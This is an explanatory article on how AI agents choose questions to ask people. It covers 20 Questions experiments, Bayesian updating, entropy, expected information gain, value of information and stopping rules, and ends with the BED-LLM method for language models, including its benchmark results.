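# How AI agents choose questions to ask people in order to gain knowledge they lack

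## What it means for a machine to learn by asking people

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal, and one action it can take is to ask a person a question. Asking makes sense when the agent lacks a fact, cannot work it out from the information it has, and can reach someone who may know. People answer slowly and lose patience, so the agent gets few answers, and some of those may be wrong. It therefore has to choose its questions carefully. Much of the research on how agents do this uses the parlour game 20 Questions as a test case.

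Chen, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-to-Ask*, built a Chinese version of a game in which a player thinks of a person, real or fictional, and an agent tries to name that person by asking yes-no questions. The agent stored players' answers in a table with a row for each of 10,440 people and a column for each of 1,819 questions. Of the roughly 19 million cells, 96% were empty, meaning they had fewer than 30 replies. The agent could ask each player 20 questions, and it used them both to work out whom the player had in mind and to collect answers for the empty cells.

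### The parts of the problem

The agent's beliefs are a set of probabilities, one for each of the 10,440 people. Before the first question, the agent does better to weight people by how often players choose them than to give everyone an equal chance, since players repeatedly choose a few famous people.

The possible questions are the columns of the table. Other agents assemble their questions from parts. In *Asking for Knowledge*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) gave an agent in a simple simulated world a template with slots for a question word, an adjective and a noun. Each word added to the vocabulary increased the number of questions the agent could ask.

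The respondent is the person or program that answers the agent's questions. Chen and colleagues tested their agent on a simulated respondent, a program that chose each reply at random, in proportion to how often real players had given it about the same person. Liu and colleagues also used a program, which returned a stored fact if the query matched one and otherwise replied that it did not know. Real players can also answer that they don't know, but unlike the stored facts, their answers can be wrong.

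The question budget is the number of questions the agent may ask before it must stop, here 20.

Finally, each cell in Chen and colleagues' record holds a probability for each of three replies: yes, no and unknown. An empty cell starts with three made-up replies, one of each kind, so each has a probability of one third. If the agent adds real replies to these, one "yes" moves the cell to one half for yes and one quarter for each of the others. Ten "yes" replies bring yes to 11 out of 13, or 85%, so a single mistaken player does little harm once others have answered.

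An agent that can explore its surroundings may not need to ask questions. In some of the tasks that Liu and colleagues designed, the agent could find everything by looking, and asking only saved it some steps. In others, stepping on a dangerous tile ended the game, and the dangerous tiles changed from one game to the next. Past experience can't show which tiles are dangerous in a new game, so only an agent that asks can succeed every time.

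### Belief before and after an answer

Suppose the agent has narrowed the field to two people, A and B, and gives each a 50% chance. It asks whether the person is a singer. In its table, 90% of the replies about A are "yes", against 20% of the replies about B. The player says yes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies each person's earlier probability by the chance of getting that reply about them, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

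P(A | yes) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

B remains possible, at 18%. If the player was mistaken, later answers can still raise B's probability, whereas a program that had ruled B out would have lost the game. For a series of replies, Chen and colleagues multiply the chances together. This treats the replies as independent once the person is fixed, which is not quite right, because a player who is wrong about someone's career will probably give several wrong answers about it.

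Saying how much the agent has learned requires a measure of how uncertain it was. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, supplied one. Learning that something of probability p has happened brings log₂(1/p) bits of information, as a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains, so unlikely news carries more. Entropy is the average of that quantity over everything that might happen:

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

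A fair coin has two outcomes of probability one half, each giving log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information, so its entropy is 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is nearly always right. A choice among eight equally likely people has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and three questions are enough to identify the person if each one halves the number of candidates, from eight to four to two to one. If half of all players choose one celebrity among the eight, and the rest choose equally among the other seven, the entropy drops to 2.4 bits.

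By the same calculation, identifying one of 10,440 equally likely people takes 13.3 bits of information. Fourteen questions would be enough if each one split the remaining candidates in half and every player answered correctly, and 20 such questions could distinguish more than a million people. Actual play falls well short of this because few questions split the candidates evenly, replies are noisy and most of the table is empty. The best agent that Chen and colleagues trained on the full table named the right person in 62% of simulated games, using all 20 questions for the search.

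In the example of the singer, the reply reduced the agent's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.68. A reply can also increase uncertainty. If the agent gave A a 90% chance and B the other 10%, then heard a reply nine times as likely under B, the two would become equally likely and the entropy would rise from 0.47 bits to 1. Uncertainty is guaranteed not to rise only on average over the possible replies. *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) calculates this average for a message sent over a noisy line by taking the uncertainty that would remain after each possible signal, weighting it by the probability of that signal, and adding the results. When the signal is a person's answer, the expected drop in entropy is the expected information gain of the question, which many agents use to rank possible questions.

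### Identification and gap filling

Identification means asking to find out which of several possibilities is true. Gap filling means asking to record facts the knowledge base lacks. A question can be excellent for one purpose and useless for the other. Suppose again that A and B are at 50% each, and that the agent has plenty of replies about whether they sing but none about whether they play chess.

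| Question | Chance of "yes" if it is A | Chance of "yes" if it is B | Belief in A after "yes" | What the table gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person a singer? | 90% | 20% | 82% | One more reply in a well-filled cell |
| Does the person play chess? | 33% | 33% | 50% | The first reply in an empty cell |

The chess question doesn't help the agent tell A from B, because as far as it can tell, any reply was equally likely from both. But it is the only one of the two questions that gives the agent a new fact. Some questions do a little of each. If the agent knew that A sings but didn't know whether B does, a "yes" to the singing question would raise the probability that the person is A to 73%. If the person turned out to be B, the reply would tell the agent whether B sings.

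The two purposes are also linked, because an answer about chess is useless until the agent knows whose row to put it in, and a wrong guess puts a false fact into the table. The agent in *Learning-to-Ask* therefore identified the person first. On a smaller table of 500 people and 500 questions, it used 17 questions to identify the person and the last three to fill in that person's row, and the player could not tell which questions served which purpose. At three replies a game, getting one reply for every empty cell of the full table would take about six million games, and many of those replies would be to questions of little use, such as whether Bill Gates played power forward.

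In gap filling, the agent is uncertain about what a cell should contain, not about what the player chose. An empty cell with three equally likely replies has an entropy of 1.58 bits, and ten "yes" replies bring it down to 0.77. But entropy alone is a poor guide to what is missing, so the agent also needs to count the replies. If 50 players call a character handsome and 50 disagree, the entropy stays near 1 bit however many more players the agent asks, even though the agent has already learned all it can, which is that people differ.

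### Facts about the world and the wishes of a user

One question in the Chinese game is "Is the character handsome?", and the game stores the replies in the same table as replies about where people were born. The table records what players say about people, which is close to the truth for birthplaces but reflects players' opinions for looks.

Asking users what they want differs from asking them for facts. When a program asks whether its user would rather fly in the morning or the evening, only that user can say, so nobody else can check the answer. The answer may also change by next week, and it belongs in a profile of the user. When the program asks which airlines fly the route, many people could answer, and the program can compare their answers because some will be wrong. Entropy calculations apply to both questions, but pooling many people's answers makes sense only for the one about airlines.

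Agents also ask questions because they have not understood something. In *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) built tasks around a chatbot that answers a teacher's questions about films, and they distinguished three problems it could ask about. First, the bot might not understand the wording. The researchers misspelled words in ways it had never seen ("movvie", "sttar") and let it ask what the teacher meant. Second, it might have the right facts but fail to connect them, and it could then ask which fact was relevant. Third, the fact might be missing. The researchers hid every record that mentioned Tom Hanks, for instance, or every record of who starred in what, and let the bot ask for the answer. The teacher later repeated the question, so the bot had to remember the answer and connect it to what it already knew. Being able to ask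 improved the bot's answers, both with a simulated teacher and with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of the three kinds of question, though, only those about missing facts can add to the bot's knowledge base.

### From hand-written knowledge to games

Cyc, the best-known early attempt to give a computer general knowledge, relied on a staff of specialists rather than on questions to the public. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains that the staff decided what to write by taking random pieces of text and looking for places where the writer relied on the reader to know something. For example, to understand that someone led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", the reader has to know that horses have heads and barns do not. The specialist looked for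 the most general version of this knowledge that was still usually true ("animals have heads") and wrote it down in logic, along with related facts that came to light, such as that a horse has only one head, that two horses do not share one, and that the head faces forward.

Lenat reported that four decades and 2,000 person-years of this work on his project, Cyc, produced tens of millions of assertions. He said hiring more people did not help, because larger teams lost coherence and got less done in total. The *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) was more critical, saying that Cyc had not become a generally useful source of common sense after 35 years, partly because questions in ordinary language never quite matched its precise symbols.

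Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the MIT Media Lab, started from the observation that every ordinary person already has the knowledge that Cyc's specialists were writing out. Its website invited volunteers to enter that knowledge in plain English. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) reports about 400,000 items from about 8,000 people. The site offered some 25 activities. In one, volunteers completed sentences such as "A hammer is for ____". In another, they read that Bob had a cold and went to the doctor, then added whatever else they assumed was true, such as that people with colds sneeze or that the doctor wore a stethoscope. Computers could parse the completed sentences more easily than free text, but Singh worried that blanks alone would capture only a small part of what people could express, so the project kept both. About a third of the items fitted none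 of the project's patterns.

The collection had more than 725,000 statements from more than 15,000 people by the time of *Beating Common Sense*, a survey of programs that used it. The survey raised the possibility of an agent that asks its user for knowledge it lacks. The quality of the collection was mixed. *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) cites an early evaluation in which 47% of the statements were general knowledge, 16% were specific facts, such as that Eritrea is part of Africa, and more than a third were neither. The paper proposed that programs collect common sense by reading instead of asking questions, because people who write web pages state it in passing.

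Volunteers had no particular reason to keep typing, and nothing guaranteed that their answers were right. Games addressed both problems. In the ESP Game, which opened in 2003, two strangers saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same word. They could not communicate, so the easiest way to agree was to describe the picture, and their agreement was some evidence that the word fitted. By July 2008, 200,000 players had supplied more than 50 million labels. Verbosity, a similar game, collected common-sense facts. One player saw a word such as "milk" and gave clues to a partner who had to guess it. The clues, such as "it is white", were the facts the designers wanted.

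These projects differed in who decided what people should tell the machine. Specialists decided for Cyc, while volunteers decided for Open Mind Common Sense, within activities set by its designers. The ESP Game usually showed pictures at random, along with "taboo" words, which were labels it already had for a picture and players could not use. This pushed players towards missing labels, but the game did not choose which gap to fill. Programs that play guessing games have more control over what they ask. Akinator, a commercial game from 2007, picks each question based on the answers so far and asks the player who they had in mind after a few wrong guesses. In 2009, researchers tried using 20 Questions to collect facts for Open Mind Common Sense. In 2018, Chen and colleagues had an agent learn which gap to fill.

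### What language models changed

Language models have since learned from text much of what these projects tried to collect. According to *KNOW* (2024), which presents a formal vocabulary for everyday knowledge, these models already encode a large part of the common sense that Cyc tried to write down, including that the noon sky is blue, that things fall downwards, and that people tend to live in families and build housing. This knowledge is hard to inspect and not always consistent, but asking thousands of volunteers basic questions, such as whether dew is wet, would now add little.

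A model trained on text lacks knowledge that nobody wrote down, knowledge that only a few people in one place have, and knowledge of what has changed since its training ended. Web search helps with recent events if someone has reported them. But a school caretaker might leave a radiator valve open every January because the pipes froze one year. Web search does not turn this up, so an agent has to ask the caretaker.

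Unlike any earlier system, a language model can phrase that question even if nobody foresaw it. The agent with the table could ask only about its 1,819 columns, and the one in the simulated world could ask only questions that fit its template. But Bayes' rule requires knowing how likely each reply is if the person is A and how likely it is if the person is B. The agent can estimate those probabilities from the past replies in a column. A newly worded question has no past replies, so the agent must estimate them another way before it can tell whether the question is worth asking within its budget.

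## How to score a question by what its answer should reveal

An agent that can estimate how likely each reply is under each possibility can calculate a question's expected information gain before asking it. In the 1950s, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing scientific experiments by this score, and the same calculation applies when an agent questions a person. Suppose a player has chosen one of eight people and the agent considers all eight equally likely. The agent's uncertainty is then 3 bits.

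### Expected information gain

Let T be the target, which is whatever the agent wants to know, and let Y be the answer. The expected information gain (EIG) is the entropy of the target now, minus the average entropy that will remain after the answer:

EIG = H(T) − Σ P(y) H(T | y)

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and H(T | y) is the entropy of the target after the agent hears y and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the player may also reply "unknown", the sum includes that as another possible answer.

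If four of the eight people are women and the agent asks whether the person is a woman, either answer leaves four equally likely candidates. This reduces the entropy from 3 bits to 2, so the question gains 1 bit. If only two of the eight are singers, a "yes" to "Is the person a singer?" leaves two candidates (1 bit), and a "no" leaves six (2.58 bits). A "yes" has a probability of 0.25, so the average remaining entropy is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2.58 = 2.19 bits, and the question gains 0.81 bits. A "yes" would gain 2 bits, but it is too unlikely to make up for the small gain from a "no".

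Wrong answers lower a question's score quickly. Suppose players answer the question about women wrongly 10% of the time. After a "yes", each of the four women has a probability of 22.5% and each of the four men has 2.5%. The entropy is then 2.47 bits, so the gain drops from 1 bit to 0.53. The agent would do about as well by naming one of the eight people at random, which gains 0.54 bits if the game reliably confirms or rejects the name.

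The same score has a second formula:

EIG = H(Y) − Σ P(t) H(Y | t)

The first term is how uncertain the agent is about the answer. The second, a sum over the possible targets t, is how uncertain it would be about the answer, on average, if it already knew the target. In the example with mistakes, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. An agent that knew whom the player had chosen would still not know whether the player would make a mistake. A mistake has a 10% chance, so the second term is 0.47 bits. The difference is again 0.53 bits.

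The formulas agree because both come from the entropy of the target and the answer taken together. An agent could learn the two in either order. Learning the person first resolves 3 bits, and learning the answer then resolves another 0.47. Learning the answer first resolves 1 bit, and learning the person then resolves another 2.47. The total is 3.47 bits both ways. If H(T | Y) and H(Y | T) stand for the averages in the two formulas, then

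H(T) + H(Y | T) = H(Y) + H(T | Y)

Subtracting H(Y | T) and H(T | Y) from both sides gives H(T) − H(T | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T). The left side is the first formula and the right side is the second. Information theorists call their shared value the mutual information between the target and the answer.

| Question about the eight people | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy of the answer if the agent knew the person | Expected information gain |
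|---|---|---|---|
| Splits them 4 to 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Splits them 2 to 6 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Splits them 4 to 4, with 10% wrong answers | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Player answers by flipping a coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second formula is often easier to use. As Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, the first requires revising the agent's beliefs separately for every possible answer to every possible question. In the Chinese guessing game, with 1,819 questions and three replies, that would mean 5,457 revisions before each turn. The second formula needs only the agent's current beliefs. It also measures entropy over a few answers instead of thousands of people, which matters even more when the target, such as a mathematical function, has infinitely many possible forms.

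### Uncertain answers that reveal nothing

A simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, is to ask the question whose answer is most uncertain. It uses the first term of the second formula and drops the other. If players never make mistakes and the agent knows the facts about every candidate, the dropped term is zero and the two rules give the same question. They also give the same question when every question is equally noisy, as Houlsby and colleagues note, because the dropped term is then the same for every question.

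Uncertainty sampling rates the coin flip as highly as the best question in the table, because the answer to each has an entropy of 1 bit. It also ranks the coin flip above the 2-to-6 split, even though the agent would learn something only from the split.

Many sensible-sounding questions are no more useful than a coin flip. "Is the person's house number odd?" has a definite answer, but an agent that knows nobody's address expects "yes" half the time whichever of the eight people it is, so the answer cannot help it choose among them. An agent that writes its own questions can produce any number of these, and uncertainty sampling favours them because the agent knows so little about the answers. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for choosing questions written by language models, gives the example of asking whether a mystery celebrity prefers thrash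 metal to death metal. The answer has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain even if the agent knew who the celebrity was. The question therefore gains only about 0.01 bits of information about the celebrity's identity, compared with 0.80 for asking whether the person is European.

Rainforth (2026), in *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design*, compared choosing questions by expected information gain with choosing them by answer entropy. Six language models from 2024 played 20 Questions using each rule, with animals, celebrities or everyday things as targets. Every model won more games with expected information gain, for every kind of target, by 5 to 25 percentage points. For example, Mistral-Large identified the celebrity in 91% of games with expected information gain and 68% with answer entropy.

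Uncertainty sampling can do worse than picking questions at random. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) tried to identify which of four economic theories best described how a person chooses between gambles. Each question offered two lotteries with different odds of losing $10, winning $10 or getting nothing, and the respondent picked one. Across 1,000 simulated respondents with noisy choices, uncertainty sampling identified the right theory less often than random questions did, and information gain identified it more often. This is probably because some pairs of lotteries are about equally attractive under all four theories. A simulated respondent offered such a pair chose almost at random, so the answer was highly uncertain but didn't help tell the theories apart.

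### Choosing one question at a time

A greedy agent always asks the question with the highest expected gain, without considering what it will ask next. With eight people and reliable questions that split the remaining candidates in half, this strategy works perfectly, because each answer gives 1 bit, the most a yes-no answer can give.

Greed fails when answers are useful only in combination. Suppose the player answers by pressing one of two buttons, and there is a 50% chance that the labels "yes" and "no" are the wrong way round for the whole game. The agent has four turns, after which it must say whom the player chose. On each turn it can do one of the following:

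- ask one of three questions that each split the eight people 4 to 4, and whose true answers together single out one person;
- ask "Is two plus two four?";
- submit one name to the game, which checks it correctly without using the buttons.

Until the agent knows whether the labels are right, a "yes" to any of the three splitting questions is equally likely for all eight people, so asking one gains 0 bits. The question about two plus two also gains 0 bits, because its answer reveals whether the labels are right but nothing about the person. Submitting a name gains 0.54 bits, so a greedy agent uses all four turns to submit names. It finds the right one half the time and otherwise guesses among the remaining four, which gives it a 62.5% chance of winning overall. An agent that plans ahead asks about two plus two, then asks the three splitting questions, and wins every time.

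This is a small version of a case that Golovin and colleagues used to prove that greedy questioning can take arbitrarily many more questions than necessary. With 1,024 people instead of eight, the plan takes 11 questions, while a greedy agent submits more than 500 names on average before it finds the right one.

One remedy is to score questions by what they reveal about the person and the buttons together, even though the agent needs to know only the person. There are 16 equally likely combinations, or 4 bits. The sum and the three splitting questions now gain 1 bit each, compared with 0.54 for a name, so even a greedy agent asks those four and wins. *Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose some hidden cause determines what the agent needs to know, and the answers are independent of each other once that cause is fixed. If any series of questions is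 worth asking, then at least one question on its own gains information about the cause.

The agent may still ask the wrong question first if its target includes too much, and it may overlook a useful question if the target includes too little. In one of Sengupta's examples, an agent can ask two questions to find out whether two coins show the same side. It can ask about either coin or about an unrelated matter with four equally likely answers. If the target is a hidden cause consisting of only the two coins, the agent asks about both and succeeds. If the hidden cause also includes the unrelated matter, asking about that gains 2 bits while asking about a coin gains 1, so the agent asks about the unrelated matter first and has only one question left for the two coins.

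Planning avoids both problems, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of turns. An agent that looks ahead must consider every question, every answer to it and every next question. For the Chinese game, that means 5,457 question-and-answer pairs for one turn, about 30 million combinations for two turns and 160 billion for three. Most agents are therefore greedy, and they often lose little by doing so. In tests on synthetic data, *Project Hermes* (2026), a system that questions people who wear health trackers, got 94% of the information gain of a three-question lookahead. It took one or two seconds to choose a question, while the lookahead took more than 30.

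Others look ahead with little computation. Sengupta tried each possible first question, assumed that the agent would continue greedily after it, and compared the results. On a set of test problems in which one answer showed where to look for the others, this did about as well as an exact three-question lookahead while searching a twelfth as much. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) instead trains a language model to look ahead. It rewards the model for what a question gains immediately, plus an estimate of how well the rest of the conversation will go, based on sampled continuations.

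### When greedy questioning is nearly as good as the best plan

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified a condition under which a greedy agent is sure to do well. It is a form of diminishing returns. Let Δ(q | ψ) be the amount by which question q should raise the agent's objective, on average, given the answers ψ it already has. The objective can be any measure of success, such as how many wrong candidates the agent has eliminated. It is adaptive submodular if, for every question q and any larger set of answers ψ′ that includes ψ,

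Δ(q | ψ) ≥ Δ(q | ψ′)

This condition means that asking other questions first never makes a question more useful. The theorem also requires that Δ is never negative, so another answer does no harm on average. When both conditions hold, a greedy agent that asks k questions achieves, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best plan with k questions achieves on average. If the agent can ask twice as many questions as the plan, the guarantee rises to 86%.

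The proof assumes that the agent's probabilities are right and that asking does not change the facts. The guarantee weakens only gradually if the probabilities are somewhat off. If some questions take more time, effort or money than others, the agent should divide each question's expected benefit by the amount it takes before comparing them.

In the game with the buttons, information gain about the person violates the condition, because a splitting question is worth 0 bits before the agent knows about the labels and 1 bit afterwards. Golovin and colleagues proposed a different objective, which counts pairs and can satisfy the condition in the same game. Two of the 16 combinations form a pair if they involve different people, since the agent must rule out at least one of them before it can give its answer. There are 112 such pairs. Asking about two plus two eliminates 84 of them whatever the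 reply, as does any splitting question, while submitting a name eliminates 38.5 on average. An agent that greedily eliminates pairs asks the right four questions and wins.

The condition also holds in the ordinary game without mistakes, if the objective is the total probability of the people the agent has ruled out. A greedy agent then prefers the most even split, as it would with information gain. Golovin and Krause prove that in this case the greedy agent needs, on average, at most (ln(1/p) + 1)² times as many questions as the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely candidate. Other proofs reduce this factor to a constant multiple of ln(1/p). For eight equally likely people, the squared bound is 28 questions, although three are enough and naming people one by one would take at most seven. The bound is useful because it grows slowly as the number of candidates increases,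 but it is little help in predicting how many questions a particular small game will take.

An agent that must choose all its questions in advance, as for a printed questionnaire, has a similar guarantee. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that building the list greedily yields at least 63% of the information that the best list of the same length would. This holds only if the answers are independent of each other once the target is known. Swapped buttons break that independence because they reverse every answer at once.

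### What an answer is worth

Information gain gives every bit the same value. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask job candidates whether they would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either answer can provide exactly one bit, but only the answer about relocating is likely to affect who gets the job.

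Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) measures an answer by how much it improves a decision. Let U(t, a) be the benefit, or utility, of taking action a when the target is t. An agent that has to act now picks the action with the highest average utility, which gives it

V(now) = max over a of Σ P(t) U(t, a)

After an answer y it will have new beliefs, perhaps a different best action, and a value V(after y). The value of information (VoI) of a question is the average improvement:

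VoI = Σ P(y) V(after y) − V(now)

The value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. It is zero if no answer would change what the agent does.

Suppose the agent has to order lunch for a guest who is one of the eight people, four of whom are vegetarians. A vegetarian meal is worth 10 points to a vegetarian and 6 to a meat eater. A meat dish is worth 0 to a vegetarian and 10 to a meat eater. If the agent doesn't ask, it should order the vegetarian meal, which averages 8 points, compared with 5 for the meat dish.

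If the agent asks "Are you a vegetarian?", it can order the right meal every time and score 10 points, so the question is worth 2 points. Suppose two of the vegetarians and two of the meat eaters are left-handed. "Are you left-handed?" also splits the eight people 4 to 4, so the agent gains 1 bit of information about who the guest is. But whatever the guest replies, half of the remaining candidates are vegetarians, so the agent orders the same meal as before and the question is worth 0 points.

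An agent can calculate the value of information only if it knows the decision and the utilities involved. Houlsby and colleagues give this as a reason to use information gain instead, since an agent may not know in advance how it will use its knowledge. De Lima and Yang point out that an oral historian who records someone's memories isn't trying to inform any single decision.

Even when the decision is known, the value of information can be a poor guide to the first few questions. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for naming the right one of the eight people. Without asking anything, it has a 1/8 chance. A question that splits them 4 to 4 raises the chance to 1/4. A question that splits them 2 to 6 also raises it to 1/4, because the agent then has a 1/2 chance a quarter of the time and a 1/6 chance otherwise. Both questions therefore have the same value of information, 1/8 of a point. Information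 gain is higher for the even split, which is the better choice because it leaves the agent better placed for its next question.

### When to stop asking

*A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) describes Lindley's own rule as performing the most informative experiment each time and stopping after gaining a preset amount of information. An agent following this rule for the lunch order could ask far too many questions. Once the guest has said "vegetarian", the agent still has 2 bits of uncertainty about who the guest is, but no reason to resolve them.

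If each question has a cost c, in the same units as the utility, the agent can subtract it from the question's value. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for agents built on language models. The agent asks the question with the highest VoI − c, and it stops asking and acts when VoI − c is not above zero for any question. Suppose each question tries the guest's patience, and the agent counts this as a cost of 0.5 points. The question about diet is then worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, so the agent asks it. After that, no further question could improve the order, so the agent stops asking.

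Mistakes make the rule more interesting. Suppose the guest's reply about diet is wrong 10% of the time, perhaps because of a bad phone line, and that a second reply would go wrong independently of the first. The first question is now worth 1.3 points, which is still more than its cost. What the agent should do next depends on the reply:

- If it heard "vegetarian", it should order. A second, contradictory reply would bring the chances back to even, and at even chances the vegetarian meal is still the better choice. Asking again would gain 0.21 bits and be worth nothing.
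- If it heard "not a vegetarian", it should check. Serving meat to a vegetarian is the worst outcome, and asking again is worth 0.54 points, just above the cost.

In both cases the agent is 90% sure of the guest's diet. A rule to keep asking until the agent reaches a fixed level of confidence would treat the two replies alike.

Dong and colleagues compared their method with rules of that kind and with agents that asked a fixed number of questions. One test mixed two guessing games, with 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. Other tests involved recommending flights and shopping online. The language models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question, the value-of-information agent matched or beat the best alternative, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand for each task and left their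 own agent untuned.

The rule can make an agent stop asking too early because it counts only the gain from the next question. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which earns 1 point for naming the right person, loses 0.15 points for each question. The first question would raise its chance of being right from 1/8 to 1/4, a gain of 0.125 points, so the agent guesses without asking. But a second question would raise the chance to 1/2, and a third would raise it to 1. Asking all three would leave the agent with 0.55 points after a deduction of 0.45, more than four times what it can expect from guessing at once. With 100 equally likely animals, the first question would add only 0.01 points, which equals one of the penalties that Dong and colleagues used. Their agent still did well, perhaps because a language model rarely considers 100 animals equally likely.

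Sengupta's remedy is to choose questions by information gain but decide when to stop by working backwards from the end of the budget. With two people left, asking is worth 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 points and guessing is worth 0.5. With four left, asking is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 and guessing 0.25. With all eight left, asking is worth 0.55 and guessing 0.125, so the agent starts by asking. This takes much less work than a full lookahead because the agent follows only one question at each point instead of all of them.

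Any such rule depends on the penalty for asking a question, which somebody has to set. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) bases it on length. Messages carry no penalty up to a certain number of words, and the penalty then rises steadily until it reaches 1 at twice that number. The user's replies count as well as the agent's questions, so a short question that needs a long answer still incurs a high penalty.

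## How language models generate and pick questions

An agent that writes its own questions has no past replies to score them with, but a language model can use its training to provide rough substitutes. In a celebrity guessing game, for example, it can list celebrities born in the 20th century and estimate how likely a player who has chosen Elvis Presley is to answer "yes" to "Is the person European?". BED-LLM, which Choudhury and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses these two abilities to score questions without retraining the model.

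### One turn of BED-LLM

Suppose the agent is playing 20 Questions about a celebrity. It has asked two questions and knows that the person is a man born in the 20th century. To choose its third question, it does the following:

1. It asks the language model for a varied list of at least 15 people who fit the answers so far, such as Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie and Elvis Presley.
2. It checks each name against each earlier answer. If the model gives the player's actual reply a probability below 20% for that person, the agent discards the name. If too few names survive, it repeats the process, up to three times. It treats all the survivors as equally likely and keeps them for the next turn if they fit the next answer.
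3. It shows the model the names and asks for 15 questions that would each divide them into roughly equal groups.
4. For every question and every name, the model estimates the probability of each reply if that person were the target. With 15 questions and 15 names, this takes 225 estimates. The agent uses them to calculate each question's expected information gain with the second formula from the previous section.
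5. It asks the question with the highest score and adds the reply to the record. Once only one name is left, it asks whether that is the person.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with five possible questions, including the two about Europe and metal from the previous section. The figures, in bits, are made up but realistic:

| Possible third question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the agent knew the person | Expected information gain |
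|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The agent already knows the answers to the first two questions. For "European?", an average of 0.17 bits of uncertainty would remain if the model were 97% or 98% sure of the answer for each person, and the names split about 40 to 60. For the question about metal, 0.88 bits would remain if the model were only 70% sure for each person.

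The agent could also work in the other direction, by taking each possible reply and asking the model who the person would then be. Both directions would give the same score if a language model's probabilities were consistent, but they are not. Choudhury and colleagues argue that the agent should ask the model for probabilities over whichever is simpler, the answer or the target. A model can express its uncertainty about the two answers to a yes-no question fairly well, but its probabilities over long or open-ended text are a poor guide to its uncertainty. For example, a model may spread its probability over many ways of writing a program even when it has no uncertainty about what the program should do.

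### Why reading the conversation is not enough

A simpler agent would leave the earlier questions and answers in the prompt and ask the model who the person might be. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had the information that the person was male and often associated with civil rights or social justice, but its list of 15 candidates included two women, Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. BED-LLM's second step removed both. Even GPT-4o often made such mistakes, and they became more common as conversations grew longer.

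The model's guesses are also too narrow. Among 200 names sampled one at a time after two rounds of questions, most were of a few famous people, notably Vincent van Gogh. BED-LLM therefore prompts the model for a varied list all at once and ignores the probability the model assigns to each name.

Choudhury and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. First, good questions produce answers that have little to do with one another, so the model must find a person who fits many separate conditions at once, which is much harder than checking one fact, such as whether Rosa Parks is male. Second, examples in a prompt may help a model mainly by showing which familiar task it faces, and no familiar task reveals which celebrity a particular player has chosen.

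The check can rule out the right person when a player makes a mistake. If a player who has chosen Hugh Laurie wrongly says that the person isn't European, the model will probably rate that reply as less than 20% likely for Laurie. The agent then discards him, and does so again whenever his name comes up, because it checks each new name against the whole conversation.

### What 20 Questions showed

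Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. They told the agent only which of the three categories the target belonged to. A second copy of the same language model, which had been given the target, answered the agent's questions. A game counted as a success if the agent's best guess at the end matched the target.

The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Qwen2.5-72B and two versions of Llama. GPT-4o identified 45% of the animals with plain prompting, where the model simply writes its next question, and 93% with BED-LLM. Gains across the 18 combinations of model and category ranged from 16 percentage points, for the smaller Llama model in the "things" category, to 72, for Mistral-Large on celebrities. The researchers report an average gain of 37.4 points, although the 18 results in their table give an average of 40.4.

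They also compared BED-LLM with simpler methods and with versions of itself that had one part changed. The running times below are for Qwen2.5-72B.

| Method | What differs from BED-LLM | GPT-4o on animals | Average of all 18 | Time for 100 animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | Nothing | 93% | 71% | 2 h 29 min |
| Answer entropy | Ignores how uncertain the answer would be if the agent knew the target | 88% | 58% | 2 h 46 min |
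| Even split | Assumes that each candidate has one certain answer | 83% | 55% | 2 h 31 min |
| Reverse estimation | Estimates the target from each imagined reply | 70% | 42% | 41 h 14 min |
| Model's choice | The model picks from the proposed questions without a score | 70% | 39% | 45 min |
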